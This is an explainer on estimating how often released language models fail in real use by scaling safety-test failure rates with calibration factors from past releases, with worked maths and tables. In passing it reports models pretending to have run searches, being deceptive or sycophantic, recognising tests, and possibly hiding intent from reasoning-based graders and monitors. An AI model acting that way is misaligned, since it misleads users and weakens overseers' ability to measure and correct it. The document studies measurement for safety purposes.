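# Using Past Model Releases to Convert Test Failure Rates into Deployment Failure Rates

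## What the ratio measures and what it is for

Before an AI company releases a language model, it tests the model for safety. A typical test is a set of prompts and a check of each reply for failures such as harassing someone, helping with a crime, or lying about what the model had done. The test failure rate is the share of test items on which the model shows a given failure. The deployment failure rate is how often the same failure occurs in real conversations after release, given here per 100,000 assistant turns, where an assistant turn is one reply by the model.

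The two rates can differ greatly. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, gives both for the company's GPT-5.4 Thinking, released in March 2026. The model produced disallowed harassing content on 21.0% of the relevant items in one of OpenAI's test sets, and in 63.4 of every 100,000 turns in real use. The first rate is about 330 times the second, so the test result would have been a poor forecast of how often the model produced such content in use.

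A company that knows the test and deployment failure rates of its earlier models can divide the deployment rate by the test rate for each past release. It can then use this ratio, called the calibration factor, to convert a new model's test result into a forecast of its deployment failure rate. The forecast helps the company decide whether to release the model, because it estimates roughly how often users will meet the failure and whether that will be more or less often than they do now. A raw test score doesn't provide either estimate.

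### Why a test failure rate is not a forecast

Much of the gap comes from the choice of prompts. Test designers want to see failures, and a test made of everyday requests would show hardly any. OpenAI's main test set for disallowed content, which Williams and colleagues call Challenging Prompts, consists of real conversations on which earlier models misbehaved. OpenAI explains in its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the model, that its older standard tests had become "relatively saturated", meaning that models already scored near the top, so it built the harder set around cases its existing models did not yet handle well. It also warns, "Error rates are not representative of average production traffic." OpenAI repeats this warning six months later in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and gives a similar one about the tests for users under 18.

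Most real use is ordinary. Of the categories of disallowed content that Williams and colleagues tracked for GPT-5.4, sexual content was the most common, and it appeared in about one turn in 900. A test set that oversamples hard cases will therefore overstate the deployment failure rate, often by a factor of hundreds.

Other differences raise the deployment rate relative to the test rate. Alan Chan, in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, an April 2024 post for the research institute GovAI, points out that a deployed model faces a much wider range of requests than anyone can try in the lab, and that users keep finding prompts the evaluators never tested. A failure that only such prompts bring out raises the deployment rate but not the test rate. GPT-5.1, for instance, habitually used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. A developer that has no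 test for such a behaviour has no test rate to convert into a deployment rate.

Models can also recognise tests. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into real use and tests. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the test failure rate will be too low. The size of this effect presumably depends on where the prompts come from. OpenAI says in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the post that accompanied the paper, that many of its conventional tests draw on real traffic and do not have this problem.

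A deployed model usually runs inside a larger system that includes safeguards such as classifiers and other filters. OpenAI runs its Challenging Prompts on the bare model, without those safeguards. Its published estimates of GPT-5.4's behaviour on representative traffic were also for the bare model, and OpenAI said it expected the true rates of violating responses to be lower because of the safeguards. Practice varies even within one document, since OpenAI ran Astra's tests for users under 18 with the protections for that age group switched on.

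The calibration factor combines the effects of hard prompts, filters and test recognition into a single number. Forecasting does not require separating them, so long as the mixture stays roughly the same.

### The factor and the forecast

Write e for the test failure rate of a past release in one failure category, and d for its deployment failure rate in the same category. The calibration factor is

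k = d / e

For a new model the developer knows the test rate, e_new, and wants the deployment rate, d_new. The forecast is

d_new = k × e_new

In an invented example, a released model failed 10% of the items in a test and then failed in 20 of every 100,000 turns in deployment. Both rates must be in the same units before dividing, so 20 per 100,000 becomes 0.0002. The ratio is then k = 0.0002 / 0.10 = 0.002. If the model's successor fails 5% of the same test, its forecast deployment failure rate is 0.002 × 0.05 = 0.0001, or 10 failures per 100,000 turns.

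When k comes from a single predecessor, the formula can also be written as d_new = d_old × (e_new / e_old). The predecessor's failure rate in real use, d_old, sets the level of the forecast, and the new test result only scales it up or down in proportion, so halving the test failure rate halves the forecast.

Software engineers were doing this a generation ago. *Accounting for realities when estimating the field failure rate of software* (2001), a Bell Labs paper, called the mismatch between system test and field the "calibration factor", estimated it from earlier releases and applied it to the test data of a new one. The mismatch arose because testers work a program much harder than its users do, as a second Bell Labs paper, *Calibrating Software Reliability Models* (2002), noted.

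OpenAI already publishes one discount of this type. Its gender bias test compares a model's answers to users with typically male and typically female names, using more than 600 prompts that the company chose to be ten times harder than normal traffic. In the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI reports the test result divided by 10, which amounts to a calibration factor of 0.1. OpenAI bases the 10 on how it chose the prompts, whereas the method described here would derive the factor from a measured deployment rate.

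Everything rests on one assumption, that the k of past releases also holds for the new model. A simplified picture of real use helps to see what this demands. Suppose that a share h of real turns resemble the hard prompts in the test, and that the rest are ordinary. The model fails on a share p of the hard turns and a share q of the ordinary ones. Then

d = h × p + (1 − h) × q

and, because the test contains only hard prompts, e = p. Dividing gives

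k = h + (1 − h) × q / p

If ordinary prompts almost never cause the failure, q is close to zero and k is the share of real use that resembles the test. A k of 0.002 would then mean that one turn in 500 resembles the test. This case is favorable because k changes only if people start to use the model differently.

The forecast can be wrong when ordinary prompts cause many of the failures. Let h be 0.1%, p 10% and q 0.01%. The deployment rate is again 20 per 100,000 and k is again 0.002, but now half of the failures come from ordinary prompts. Suppose the developer trains the next model on difficult cases and halves p without changing q. The test rate drops to 5% and the formula forecasts 10 failures per 100,000, but the true rate is 15. k has risen from 0.002 to 0.003, even though the test, the users and the filters are the same. Such a change in k between releases is called drift, and a developer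 cannot detect it from the test results alone.

### Hard tests and easy tests

The factor depends on the test set as much as on the model. The same invented model has 20 failures per 100,000 turns in deployment. It fails 10% of the items on the hard set, so k is 0.002 and the deployment rate is far lower than the test rate. Suppose the company also keeps an easy set of blunt requests that nearly every model refuses, and the model fails only one item in 10,000. That is 10 per 100,000, so k is 2 and the deployment rate is higher than the test rate. Only the test set differs between the two cases, so a factor from one test set is useless for converting results from another.

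Developers run both kinds of test set on the same model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports results for two open-weight models on a standard set and on a harder set of longer conversations that are closer to real traffic. Both models generally scored within one or two points of an earlier model, o4-mini, on the standard set, but tended to do significantly better than it on the harder one. A reader who saw only the standard-set results might conclude that little had changed.

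A model that passes 98% of a test fails twice as often as one that passes 99%, so under the formula its forecast deployment failure rate is also twice as high. On an easy test, that doubling may come from only a handful of items.

Factors above 1 are probably rare in practice because an easy test set of normal size will mostly produce no failures, and the factor can't be calculated when the test failure rate is zero. On a set of 500 items, the lowest rate above zero is one failure, or 200 per 100,000. GPT-5.4's deployment rate was below that in 16 of the 20 categories that Williams and colleagues tracked. Hard sets can also produce no failures. All four of the GPT-5-series models in the paper had none for extremism on Challenging Prompts, though each produced some extremist content in real use.

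### Errors as ratios

Deployment rates differ widely between categories. For GPT-5.4, they ranged from 2.2 per 100,000 turns for reasoning in which the model stated that it was in a test to 322.3 for fabricated facts. A forecast that is off by 5 per 100,000 would be excellent for fabricated facts, but for statements about being in a test it could be more than three times the true rate.

For this reason it makes sense to compare rates on a logarithmic scale, where equal ratios take up equal distances: the step from 2 to 4 is as long as the step from 200 to 400. The scale also suits the formula. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum,

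log d_new = log k + log e_new

so that the factor becomes a constant shift between test and deployment, and ordinary averages and standard deviations can describe how much that shift varies from release to release. Nor can a range on this scale run below zero, as "5 per 100,000, give or take 8" does.

The matching measure of accuracy is the multiplicative error, which is the larger of forecast/outcome and outcome/forecast. A perfect forecast scores 1x. In OpenAI's example, the true rate is 10 per 100,000, and forecasts of 15 and 6.67 per 100,000 are both wrong by 1.5x. Williams and colleagues prefer this measure because they care less about the absolute error than about over- or underestimates large enough to change how often one should expect a harm to occur.

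The measure hides the direction of an error and its absolute size, both of which a decision-maker would want to know. A forecast of half the true rate and a forecast of double the true rate both score 2x, but with the low forecast a developer may release a model that is worse than expected. Chan makes the same point about predictions in general, that overestimating a model's safety may be worse than underestimating it. Absolute size matters because a forecast of 2 failures per 100,000 turns that is too low by 2x means two unexpected failures in that many turns, while the same error on a forecast of 300 means 300. Multiplicative errors are best read alongside the forecast and true rates.

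### The forecast to beat

A small multiplicative error is weak evidence by itself that a method is useful, because a very simple forecast may do just as well. That forecast, which Williams and colleagues call the previous-rate baseline, assumes the new model will fail in deployment as often as its predecessor did. It requires only the last model's deployment record, so any method that uses test results has to beat it to justify the extra work.

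In the invented example, the no-change forecast is 20 failures per 100,000 and the calibrated forecast is 10. If the new model's actual rate is 12, the calibrated forecast is off by 1.2x and the no-change forecast by about 1.7x. If the actual rate is 18, the calibrated forecast is off by 1.8x and the no-change forecast by only 1.1x. The two forecasts are equally wrong at their geometric mean, √(10 × 20), or about 14. So although the test rate fell by half, the deployment rate has to fall by more than about 29% for the test result to improve the forecast. When the test rate has not changed, a calibration factor taken from the predecessor alone gives exactly the no-change forecast.

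The no-change forecast is a strong baseline because successive models from one company often behave similarly. Many of GPT-5.4's failure rates were close to GPT-5.2's, and OpenAI's far more elaborate method of replaying real conversations through the new model did not beat the no-change forecast on average across the 20 categories.

Chan's post gives the general argument for scoring forecasts this way. He proposed "prediction evaluations", in which a developer sees the results of some tests, predicts the results of others without running them, and is graded. He reasoned that a developer that cannot predict how its model will do on further tests probably cannot predict what the model will do in the world either. He suggested, as one standard, that the developer should outperform a control group that knows only basic facts about the model, such as its size. Chan's proposal scores predictions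 against more tests, which are only a stand-in for real use. A company that measures deployment rates after release can score its forecasts against real use directly, and can use the no-change forecast in place of the control group.

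## Collecting matched test and deployment rates

Calculating a calibration factor requires a test failure rate and a deployment failure rate for the same release and failure category. Both rates in this matched pair must use the same failure definition, grader (the model or person that labels each reply as a failure or not), model version and safeguards. The developer must also state whose conversations it counted, between which dates, and whether it counted turns, conversations or users.

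Category names don't reliably show how categories are defined. In its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), OpenAI renamed its violence test "gore" and merged its hate and harassment tests into one. The violence test itself did not change, so its rate can still be matched with a deployment rate for violence, but a deployment rate for hate alone no longer has a matching test rate.

A model's name also does not identify its exact version, because companies adjust models after release and rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. In its system cards, OpenAI scores the latest versions of earlier models, so a score for GPT-5.1 published in March 2026 may belong to a slightly different model from the one people used in November 2025.

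Safeguards can make the deployment rate differ from the test rate even when the model is the same. GPT-5.5 Instant failed 19.4% of OpenAI's test items on sexual content, up from 14.3% for its predecessor. OpenAI ran the test without safeguards, but ChatGPT has a filter intended to keep graphic erotic content from users. If a developer counts only the failures users see, the deployment rate depends on the filter as well as the model, and a conversion factor from past releases will be too high if the filter gets stronger. Counting replies before filtering avoids this problem, but the forecast is then of how often the model writes failing replies rather than how often users see them.

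The dates matter because the same model's failure rates in launch week can differ from its rates two months later. Williams and colleagues found that, at the median, a category's rate varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next. Some of the variation within a deployment came from changes to system prompts and other adjustments, rather than from users.

Rates per turn are easy to confuse with rates per conversation. GPT-5.4 produced harassing content in 63.4 of every 100,000 turns. If every conversation had ten assistant turns and failures occurred at random, about 630 of every 100,000 conversations would contain at least one. If failures instead came four to a conversation, about 160 would. Converting between the two rates requires knowing how failures cluster, so counting in the desired unit from the start is safer.

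### OpenAI's data on four models

Williams and colleagues published the main public set of matched pairs, which covers GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. All four are "Thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer. The deployment rates come from about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 of these are from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 are from each of the other three.

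The team used only conversations from users who allow OpenAI to improve its models with their data. It excluded Temporary Chats, OpenAI employees, ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding product Codex, the API through which other companies build on the models, and, for technical reasons, conversations with file attachments. A factor from this data therefore applies to ordinary ChatGPT conversations without attachments, and may not hold for a company's customer service bot running on the same model. People who want help with something forbidden may also prefer Temporary Chats or refuse to share their data, in which case the measured rates would be too low even for ChatGPT.

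The team used GPT-5 Thinking to label the conversations, with a separate grading prompt for each category, and had it judge only the last assistant turn. The same grader labeled conversations from all four models, so their deployment rates are comparable. The test rates come from the Challenging Prompts results in the GPT-5.4 system card. That card does not cover GPT-5, and the test's graders had changed since the original GPT-5 card, so the team recomputed GPT-5's rates.

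Nine categories have both rates. Each cell below gives the test failure rate, then the deployment failure rate per 100,000 assistant turns.

| Category | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 24.1% / 32.0 | 29.4% / 70.4 | 19.0% / 56.0 | 21.0% / 63.4 |
| Hate | 11.7% / 11.4 | 15.9% / 38.0 | 2.1% / 17.8 | 5.7% / 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 5.4% / 69.4 | 6.6% / 53.0 | 3.9% / 88.7 | 6.7% / 110.2 |
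| Sexual content involving minors | 0.9% / 2.4 | 8.7% / 9.4 | 0.9% / 7.2 | 3.4% / 12.3 |
| Violence | 9.1% / 7.7 | 14.5% / 11.3 | 9.1% / 11.4 | 16.9% / 13.7 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 1.8% / 35.2 | 4.1% / 19.7 | 2.1% / 24.9 | 2.9% / 15.9 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4% / 31.0 | 16.3% / 23.6 | 7.7% / 13.2 | 0.0% / 11.4 |
| Self-harm | 5.1% / 5.6 | 7.2% / 5.5 | 4.7% / 5.0 | 1.3% / 3.7 |
| Extremism | 0.0% / 0.1 | 0.0% / 2.0 | 0.0% / 0.8 | 0.0% / 4.6 |

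Five of the 36 pairs have a test rate of zero, so the ratio cannot use them as they stand.

Eleven more categories have a deployment rate but no matching test rate. Nine of them are behaviours, such as lying about tools, that Challenging Prompts does not cover. The GPT-5.4 card does include tests for the other two, mental health and emotional reliance. In those tests, OpenAI scores every assistant message in a long conversation with a simulated user, whereas Challenging Prompts scores only the final reply.

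The time windows differ between models. For GPT-5.4, the team fixed the window in advance, from 7 to 21 days after release. The windows for the other three models start on launch day and run for between four weeks (GPT-5.1) and fourteen (GPT-5). GPT-5.2's window runs from 11 December to 31 January, which includes the holidays, when people may well use ChatGPT differently. The other windows cover an autumn, a few weeks before Christmas and two weeks in March, so any comparison of the four models also compares different times of year.

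The published sample sizes also do not fully explain the rates. GPT-5's rate for extremism is 0.1 per 100,000 turns, but a single case in 200,000 turns would give 0.5, so at least that figure must come from a larger sample. Raw counts would be better for calculating error bars. Rates can also be miscopied. The team listed GPT-5.2's deployment rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 in the forecasts it registered before looking at GPT-5.4's outcomes, but the correct figure was 267.7.

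### What Challenging Prompts measures

OpenAI replaced its saturated standard test with Challenging Prompts, originally called Production Benchmarks. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the new set covers several languages, as the old one did, but has conversations that run over many turns.

The set is hard partly because its conversations are long. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) describes them as close to a "worst case", typically very long and with bad behaviour by past models in the earlier turns. A model that continues such a conversation has to depart from how the assistant has apparently been behaving for some time, which few real conversations require.

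Choosing prompts by past failures can also distort comparisons between models. If most of the prompts come from GPT-5's failures, they will be harder for GPT-5 than for a later model that fails just as often but on different prompts. If this raises GPT-5's test rate from 10% to 15% and leaves the later model's at 10%, GPT-5's factor will be a third too low, and so will the forecast for the later model. The size of the effect depends on which models supplied the prompts, so it can change whenever the developer adds more prompts.

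OpenAI leaves its safeguards out of the test to see whether the model's behaviour is acceptable without them. The deployment rates paired with these test rates should therefore also exclude the effect of safeguards.

### Why old models need new scores

A developer can't reliably collect test rates by copying them from its old system cards, because the same model's rate can differ between cards even when each is copied correctly. In the data above, GPT-5.1 failed 16.3% of the items on non-violent wrongdoing, meaning it complied with requests about illegal conduct that involves no direct physical violence. This matches its score of 0.837 in the GPT-5.4 card. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published seven weeks later, reports a score of 0.990 for the same model in the same category, a failure rate of 1.0%.

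The table below shows the failure rates for this category since GPT-5.1's launch. The later rows draw on OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which introduced GPT-5.2 and lists the category simply as "Illicit", and *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

| System card | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, November 2025 | 14.0% | | |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 14.4% | 4.7% | |
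| GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 16.3% | 7.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% |

OpenAI gives no reason for the drop in this category. The closest it comes is a broad warning in the GPT-5.6 card that readers should generally not compare scores from different cards, because "policies, graders, datasets, and other measurement details evolve over time". It had made a similar point with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026, writing that it was continually improving these tests and their categories.

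Between March and April, seven of the nine scores changed for both GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, but none changed for GPT-5.4. An update to the older models could explain a change in one of them, but is unlikely to explain a jump in both at once. The most likely explanation is that in March OpenAI had already scored GPT-5.4 with a newer method and the older models with an earlier one, then rescored the older models with the newer method in April.

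The Instant models, which answer without long reasoning, show the same pattern. GPT-5.1 Instant failed 14.7% of the items on non-violent wrongdoing at launch. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), from March, reports a failure rate of 34.4% for the same model, and the GPT-5.5 Instant card, from two months later, reports 9.3%. The rate for GPT-5.3 Instant, the newest model in March, barely changed between the two cards, from 7.9% to 7.3%. The ranking changed too, since GPT-5.3 Instant looked much safer than GPT-5.2 Instant in March (7.9% against 16.8%) but slightly worse in May (7.3% against 5.3%).

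If this reading is right, the March comparison in the main dataset is unsound for non-violent wrongdoing. The test rate fell from 7.7% for GPT-5.2 to 0.0% for GPT-5.4, and OpenAI called the improvement statistically significant. In the April scores, it fell only from 0.7% to 0.0%. The April scores fit the deployment data better, because the deployment rate fell only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000. Using 1.0% instead of 16.3% as GPT-5.1's test rate also makes its calibration factor sixteen times as large.

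Scores in a single table are safer to compare, but they may still come from different methods. OpenAI had merged the hate and harassment categories by the time of the GPT-5.6 card, but the card's hate scores for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 match their pre-merger scores to three decimals. Their scores in the other seven categories are also unchanged. OpenAI appears to have carried over the old scores and run the merged test only on the newer models.

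Deployment rates need the same care. The GPT-5.4 card includes rates for GPT-5.2 on a sample of recent traffic, some of which differ from those Williams and colleagues later published for the same model. The harassment rates are nearly identical, at 56 per 100,000. Sexual content is 59.5 in the card and 88.7 in the paper, and hate is 27.1 in the card and 17.8 in the paper. These gaps of about 1.5x, in both directions, are as large as many of the changes between models that a forecast would have to predict.

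To fix this, the developer can rerun every past model on the current test set, with the current grader, at the same time as the new model. This requires keeping old models available after they have left the product. If a model is no longer available but its test replies were saved, the new grader can still relabel them, but they don't help if the test prompts have changed. In that case, the developer can score several models that are still available on both the old and new test sets to estimate how much the scores shift, though the table above suggests that the shift may vary a great deal by model. The developer should also regrade saved deployment conversations with the new grader.

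### When the grader makes mistakes

Graders miss some failures and flag some acceptable replies. Let t be the true failure rate, s the share of true failures that the grader catches (the detection rate), and f the share of acceptable replies that it wrongly flags (the false-positive rate). The rate that the developer records is

detected rate = s × t + f × (1 − t)

In deployment t is tiny, so this is very nearly s × t + f.

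Take missed failures first, with f at zero. Write E and D for a past model's true test and deployment failure rates, and s_e and s_d for the detection rates on each side. The recorded rates are then e = s_e × E and d = s_d × D, and the forecast for a new model is

d_new = (s_d × D) / (s_e × E) × (s_e × E_new) = s_d × (D / E) × E_new

The test's detection rate cancels, leaving the true forecast multiplied by s_d. This product is the number of failures the developer will detect in deployment. Neither detection rate has to be high, or even known, as long as both stay the same from release to release.

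Suppose that a grader catches 80% of failures both on the test and in deployment. A past model truly fails 12.5% of the test and 25 of every 100,000 deployment turns, so the developer records 10% and 20 per 100,000, and k is 0.002. The new model truly fails 6.25% of the test and 12.5 of every 100,000 deployment turns. The developer records 5% on the test, forecasts 10 failures per 100,000 turns, and later detects 10. The forecast matches the detected rate, but the grader misses another 2.5 failures per 100,000 turns.

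The forecast can be wrong if the grader's detection rate changes between releases. For example, the new model might behave exactly like the old one, but the developer has switched to a test grader that catches only 60% of failures. The test rate then drops from 10% to 7.5% and the forecast from 20 to 15, so the model looks 25% safer. If the old grader still labels the deployment data, the measured deployment rate will be 20, and the forecast will have been too low by a factor of 1.33. If the new grader labels both the test and deployment data, the measured deployment rate will be 15 and the forecast will be correct. With one grader on both sides, a change in its detection rate also cancels, if it affects both sides equally. But the new model will still look safer than its predecessor, whose recorded rate is 20, until the developer relabels the predecessor's conversations with the new grader.

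OpenAI's harassment forecasts show how large such a shift can be. In April the company forecast that GPT-5.5 would produce harassing content in about 56 of every 100,000 turns. In July it forecast 8.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, although it expected the two models to produce about the same amount of disallowed content overall and found no significant change in harassment. Most of the drop must therefore come from changes in measurement. OpenAI says it had changed its forecasting pipeline too much to fairly check the April forecasts against GPT-5.5's real rates.

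The detection rate can also change while the grader stays the same, because some failures are easier to spot than others. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI tested a monitor that looks for misbehaviour by its internal coding agents. It caught 97.6% of clearly serious cases and 69% of borderline ones. If one model's failures were all clearly serious and its successor's were half clearly serious and half borderline, detection would fall from about 98% to 83%. The monitor would then catch about 15% fewer failures in the successor, even if both models failed equally often. These detection rates are rough because they come from only 21 clearly serious and 63 borderline transcripts.

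New kinds of failure are even harder to detect. When OpenAI removed each known category in turn from the monitor's instructions, the monitor rated fewer than half of the serious cases from the removed categories as serious. Deceptive behaviour may also become harder to detect, because the graders that Williams and colleagues used for it read the model's written reasoning. They warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intent. The graders would then catch less deception, and the models would appear more honest.

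A constant false-positive rate sets a minimum for recorded failure rates, which makes rare failures look more stable than they are. Suppose a grader catches every failure but also flags 5 of every 100,000 acceptable replies. If a rare failure rises from 1 to 4 per 100,000, the recorded rate rises from 6 to 9, so a fourfold increase looks like a 1.5-fold one. If a common failure rises from 200 to 800, the recorded rate rises from 205 to 805, which still looks nearly fourfold. False positives also make the no-change forecast look more accurate than it is, because that forecast does well whenever recorded rates stay about the same.

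Keeping the floor low requires an extremely precise grader. A grader that wrongly flags one acceptable reply in a thousand would add 100 flags per 100,000, more than GPT-5.4's entire recorded rate in 15 of the 20 tracked categories. To show with 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is below 1 per 100,000, a developer would need about 300,000 acceptable replies without one false flag. The deployment data already provide an upper limit, since false flags cannot exceed total flags. GPT-5.2's recorded rate for extremism was 0.8 per 100,000 turns, so the grader made at most about 0.8 false flags per 100,000 turns in that category, subject to sampling noise. For harassment, the limit is 56.

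False positive rates can also vary between models, and this variation looks just like a change in model behavior. GPT-5.5 at first failed 13.2% of the hate test. OpenAI traced these failures to requests to translate text containing disallowed content, and its policies permit such translations. OpenAI also suspects that removing personal details from conversations creates false flags for fabricated facts, possibly more for one model than for another.

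A developer that knows both error rates can solve the first equation for the true rate:

t = (detected rate − f) / (s − f)

With 20 detected failures per 100,000, f at 5 per 100,000 and s at 80%, the true rate is about 19 per 100,000. People can estimate the false flags with fairly little work by checking a sample of what the grader flagged. Missed failures take much more work to find, because they are scattered among hundreds of thousands of replies the grader didn't flag. That is a good reason to forecast detected failures and focus on keeping detection constant.

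### Pairs from A/B tests

A company can collect some deployment data before the full release through an A/B test, in which it gives the new model to a random share of users and compares the results with the current model's. OpenAI's cards include a few of these comparisons alongside the test results. They are less closely matched than the pairs above, but they cover failures that Challenging Prompts leaves out.

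One example is sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. On OpenAI's test, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for gpt-5-main, the fast model in the GPT-5 system, a 64% drop. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies became 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI published only relative changes for deployment, so outsiders cannot compute a calibration factor. A forecast that the deployment rate would fall in proportion to the test score does not require one, and it would have been off by about 1.2x for free users and 1.4x for paying users. A forecast of no change would have been off by more than 3x for both.

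The forecast is less accurate for deception. On prompts like those that had drawn deception from earlier models, GPT-5.1 was deceptive 11.8% of the time and GPT-5.2 5.4%. In A/B traffic, OpenAI found rates of 7.7% and 1.6%. Multiplying GPT-5.1's 7.7% by the ratio of the two test rates (5.4/11.8) gives a forecast of 3.5% for GPT-5.2, about 2.2 times the observed rate. This is still closer than assuming no change from GPT-5.1, which gives a forecast 4.8 times the observed rate.

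GPT-5.1 Thinking failed more of the test items for emotional reliance, where a model encourages unhealthy dependence on itself, than GPT-5 Thinking did (21.5% compared with 18.8%), but OpenAI measured an improvement in the A/B test "with high statistical confidence". Most of OpenAI's other early measurements for sensitive conversations were too uncertain to confirm or contradict the tests, because failures were rare and the A/B tests were small.

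## Computing the factor for each past release

Each calibration factor is a deployment failure rate published by Williams and colleagues divided by the matching Challenging Prompts failure rate. This gives 31 factors, which the paper doesn't list. GPT-5, for example, produced disallowed violent content in 7.7 of every 100,000 deployment turns and on 9.1% of the test items, so its factor for violence is 0.000077 / 0.091, or 0.00085. Each percentage point of test failure corresponded to 0.85 failures per 100,000 deployment turns.

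The last two columns below give the ratio of the highest value to the lowest across releases in each category, first for the factor and then for the deployment rate.

| Category | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | Factor, high ÷ low | Deployment rate, high ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 0.00133 | 0.00239 | 0.00295 | 0.00302 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Hate | 0.00097 | 0.00239 | 0.00848 | 0.00684 | 8.7 | 3.4 |
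| Sexual content | 0.01285 | 0.00803 | 0.02274 | 0.01645 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.00267 | 0.00108 | 0.00800 | 0.00362 | 7.4 | 5.1 |
| Violence | 0.00085 | 0.00078 | 0.00125 | 0.00081 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 0.01956 | 0.00480 | 0.01186 | 0.00548 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing (ratios for first three releases) | 0.00272 | 0.00145 | 0.00171 | none | 1.9 | 2.3 |
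| Self-harm | 0.00110 | 0.00076 | 0.00106 | 0.00285 | 3.7 | 1.5 |
| Extremism | none | none | none | none | none | over 30 |

Factors differ greatly between categories. For GPT-5.4, the factor for sexual content is 20 times the factor for violence, presumably in part because people ask ChatGPT for erotica more often than for gore. A developer therefore can't use one category's factor for another, or one average factor for all of them.

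The factor is steadiest for violence, at 0.00085, 0.00078, 0.00125 and 0.00081 over the four releases, with no trend. Using any one of these values in place of another would give an error of at most 1.6x, so the average of all four is a sensible choice for the next model.

For hate, the factors from the oldest release to the newest are 0.0010, 0.0024, 0.0085 and 0.0068. Using GPT-5's factor would have made the forecast for GPT-5.2 almost nine times too low. The average of the four is well below the two recent values and well above the oldest, so the forecaster has to judge whether the recent level will last and can't do so from these numbers alone.

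The timing of the jump also depends on which system card the test rates come from. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI revised GPT-5.2's failure rate on the hate test up from 2.1% to 7.3% and GPT-5.1's from 15.9% to 19.2%, but left GPT-5.4's at 5.7%. With those scores, the hate factors for the last three releases are 0.0020, 0.0024 and 0.0068, so the jump comes one release later. The violence factors become 0.0006, 0.0009 and 0.0008, still within about 1.6x of one another. The table uses the older scores because the newer card leaves out GPT-5.

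In six of the eight categories with factors, the factor varied more between releases than the deployment rate did. For self-harm, GPT-5.4's test failure rate was less than a third of GPT-5.2's, but its deployment rate fell only from 5.0 to 3.7 per 100,000, so the factor nearly tripled. Dividing by the test rate mostly adds variation in this data, although it should remove variation by accounting for how badly each model behaves. Some of the added variation could be sampling noise, since each factor combines the errors of two measured rates.

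### Sampling error

Suppose that a model fails K of n test items. The measured rate e = K/n has a standard error of √(e(1 − e)/n). Dividing this by e gives the relative error, which for small errors is also the standard error of the natural logarithm of e:

SE(log e) ≈ √((1 − e) / K)

The same formula holds for the deployment rate, except that 1 − d is so close to 1 that it drops out. The test items and the real conversations are separate samples, so their variances add:

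SE(log k) ≈ √((1 − e) / test failures + 1 / deployment failures)

If failures are rare on the test too, the formula shortens to √(1/test failures + 1/deployment failures). The 1 − e corrects for high test rates. Leaving it out would overstate the test's share of the variance by about 40% for GPT-5.1's 29.4% rate on harassment, but by only 5% at a test rate of 5%.

The formula uses counts of failures, which nobody outside OpenAI can calculate from the published data. Williams and colleagues give rates per turn but sample sizes in conversations, and OpenAI doesn't state how many prompts each test category contains. So the counts in the next example are invented.

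Suppose a model fails 40 of 400 test items and 100 of 500,000 deployment turns, so k is 0.002. The standard error of log k is √(0.9/40 + 1/100), or 0.18. A 95% range for log k extends 1.96 standard errors either way. To get the range for k, divide and multiply 0.002 by e^0.35, or 1.42, which gives about 0.0014 to 0.0028.

Most of this uncertainty comes from the test. Collecting ten times as many conversations would reduce the standard error only to 0.15, and doubling the test to 800 items would reduce it slightly more. Writing and grading 400 more prompts is probably much cheaper than grading 4.5 million more turns. The relative uncertainty in the test failure rate also grows as models improve. If the next model fails only 8 of the 400 items, with the same 100 failures in deployment, the standard error doubles to 0.36 and k is uncertain by a factor of two in either direction.

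OpenAI's real test sets may be smaller than 400 items. In the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI describes the model as generally on par with GPT-5.2, even though GPT-5.4's failure rate for violence was 16.9% and GPT-5.2's was 9.1%. If OpenAI means that this increase was not statistically significant, then by an ordinary two-sample test, the violence set had fewer than about 140 prompts, and GPT-5.2 failed at most 13 of them.

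The formula also assumes that failures occur independently. If the 100 deployment failures came from 25 users with four failures each, they would provide little more information than 25 independent failures, and the standard error would rise from 0.18 to 0.25. A developer with the raw data can allow for this by drawing users at random with replacement, recalculating k, repeating this a few thousand times and taking the standard deviation of the resulting values of log k (bootstrapping).

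### Separating noise from real differences

The between-release spread is the standard deviation of log k across releases, which is 0.22 for violence and 1.00 for hate. Each figure includes both sampling noise and real differences between releases, and only the real differences show how far the next release's true factor might move.

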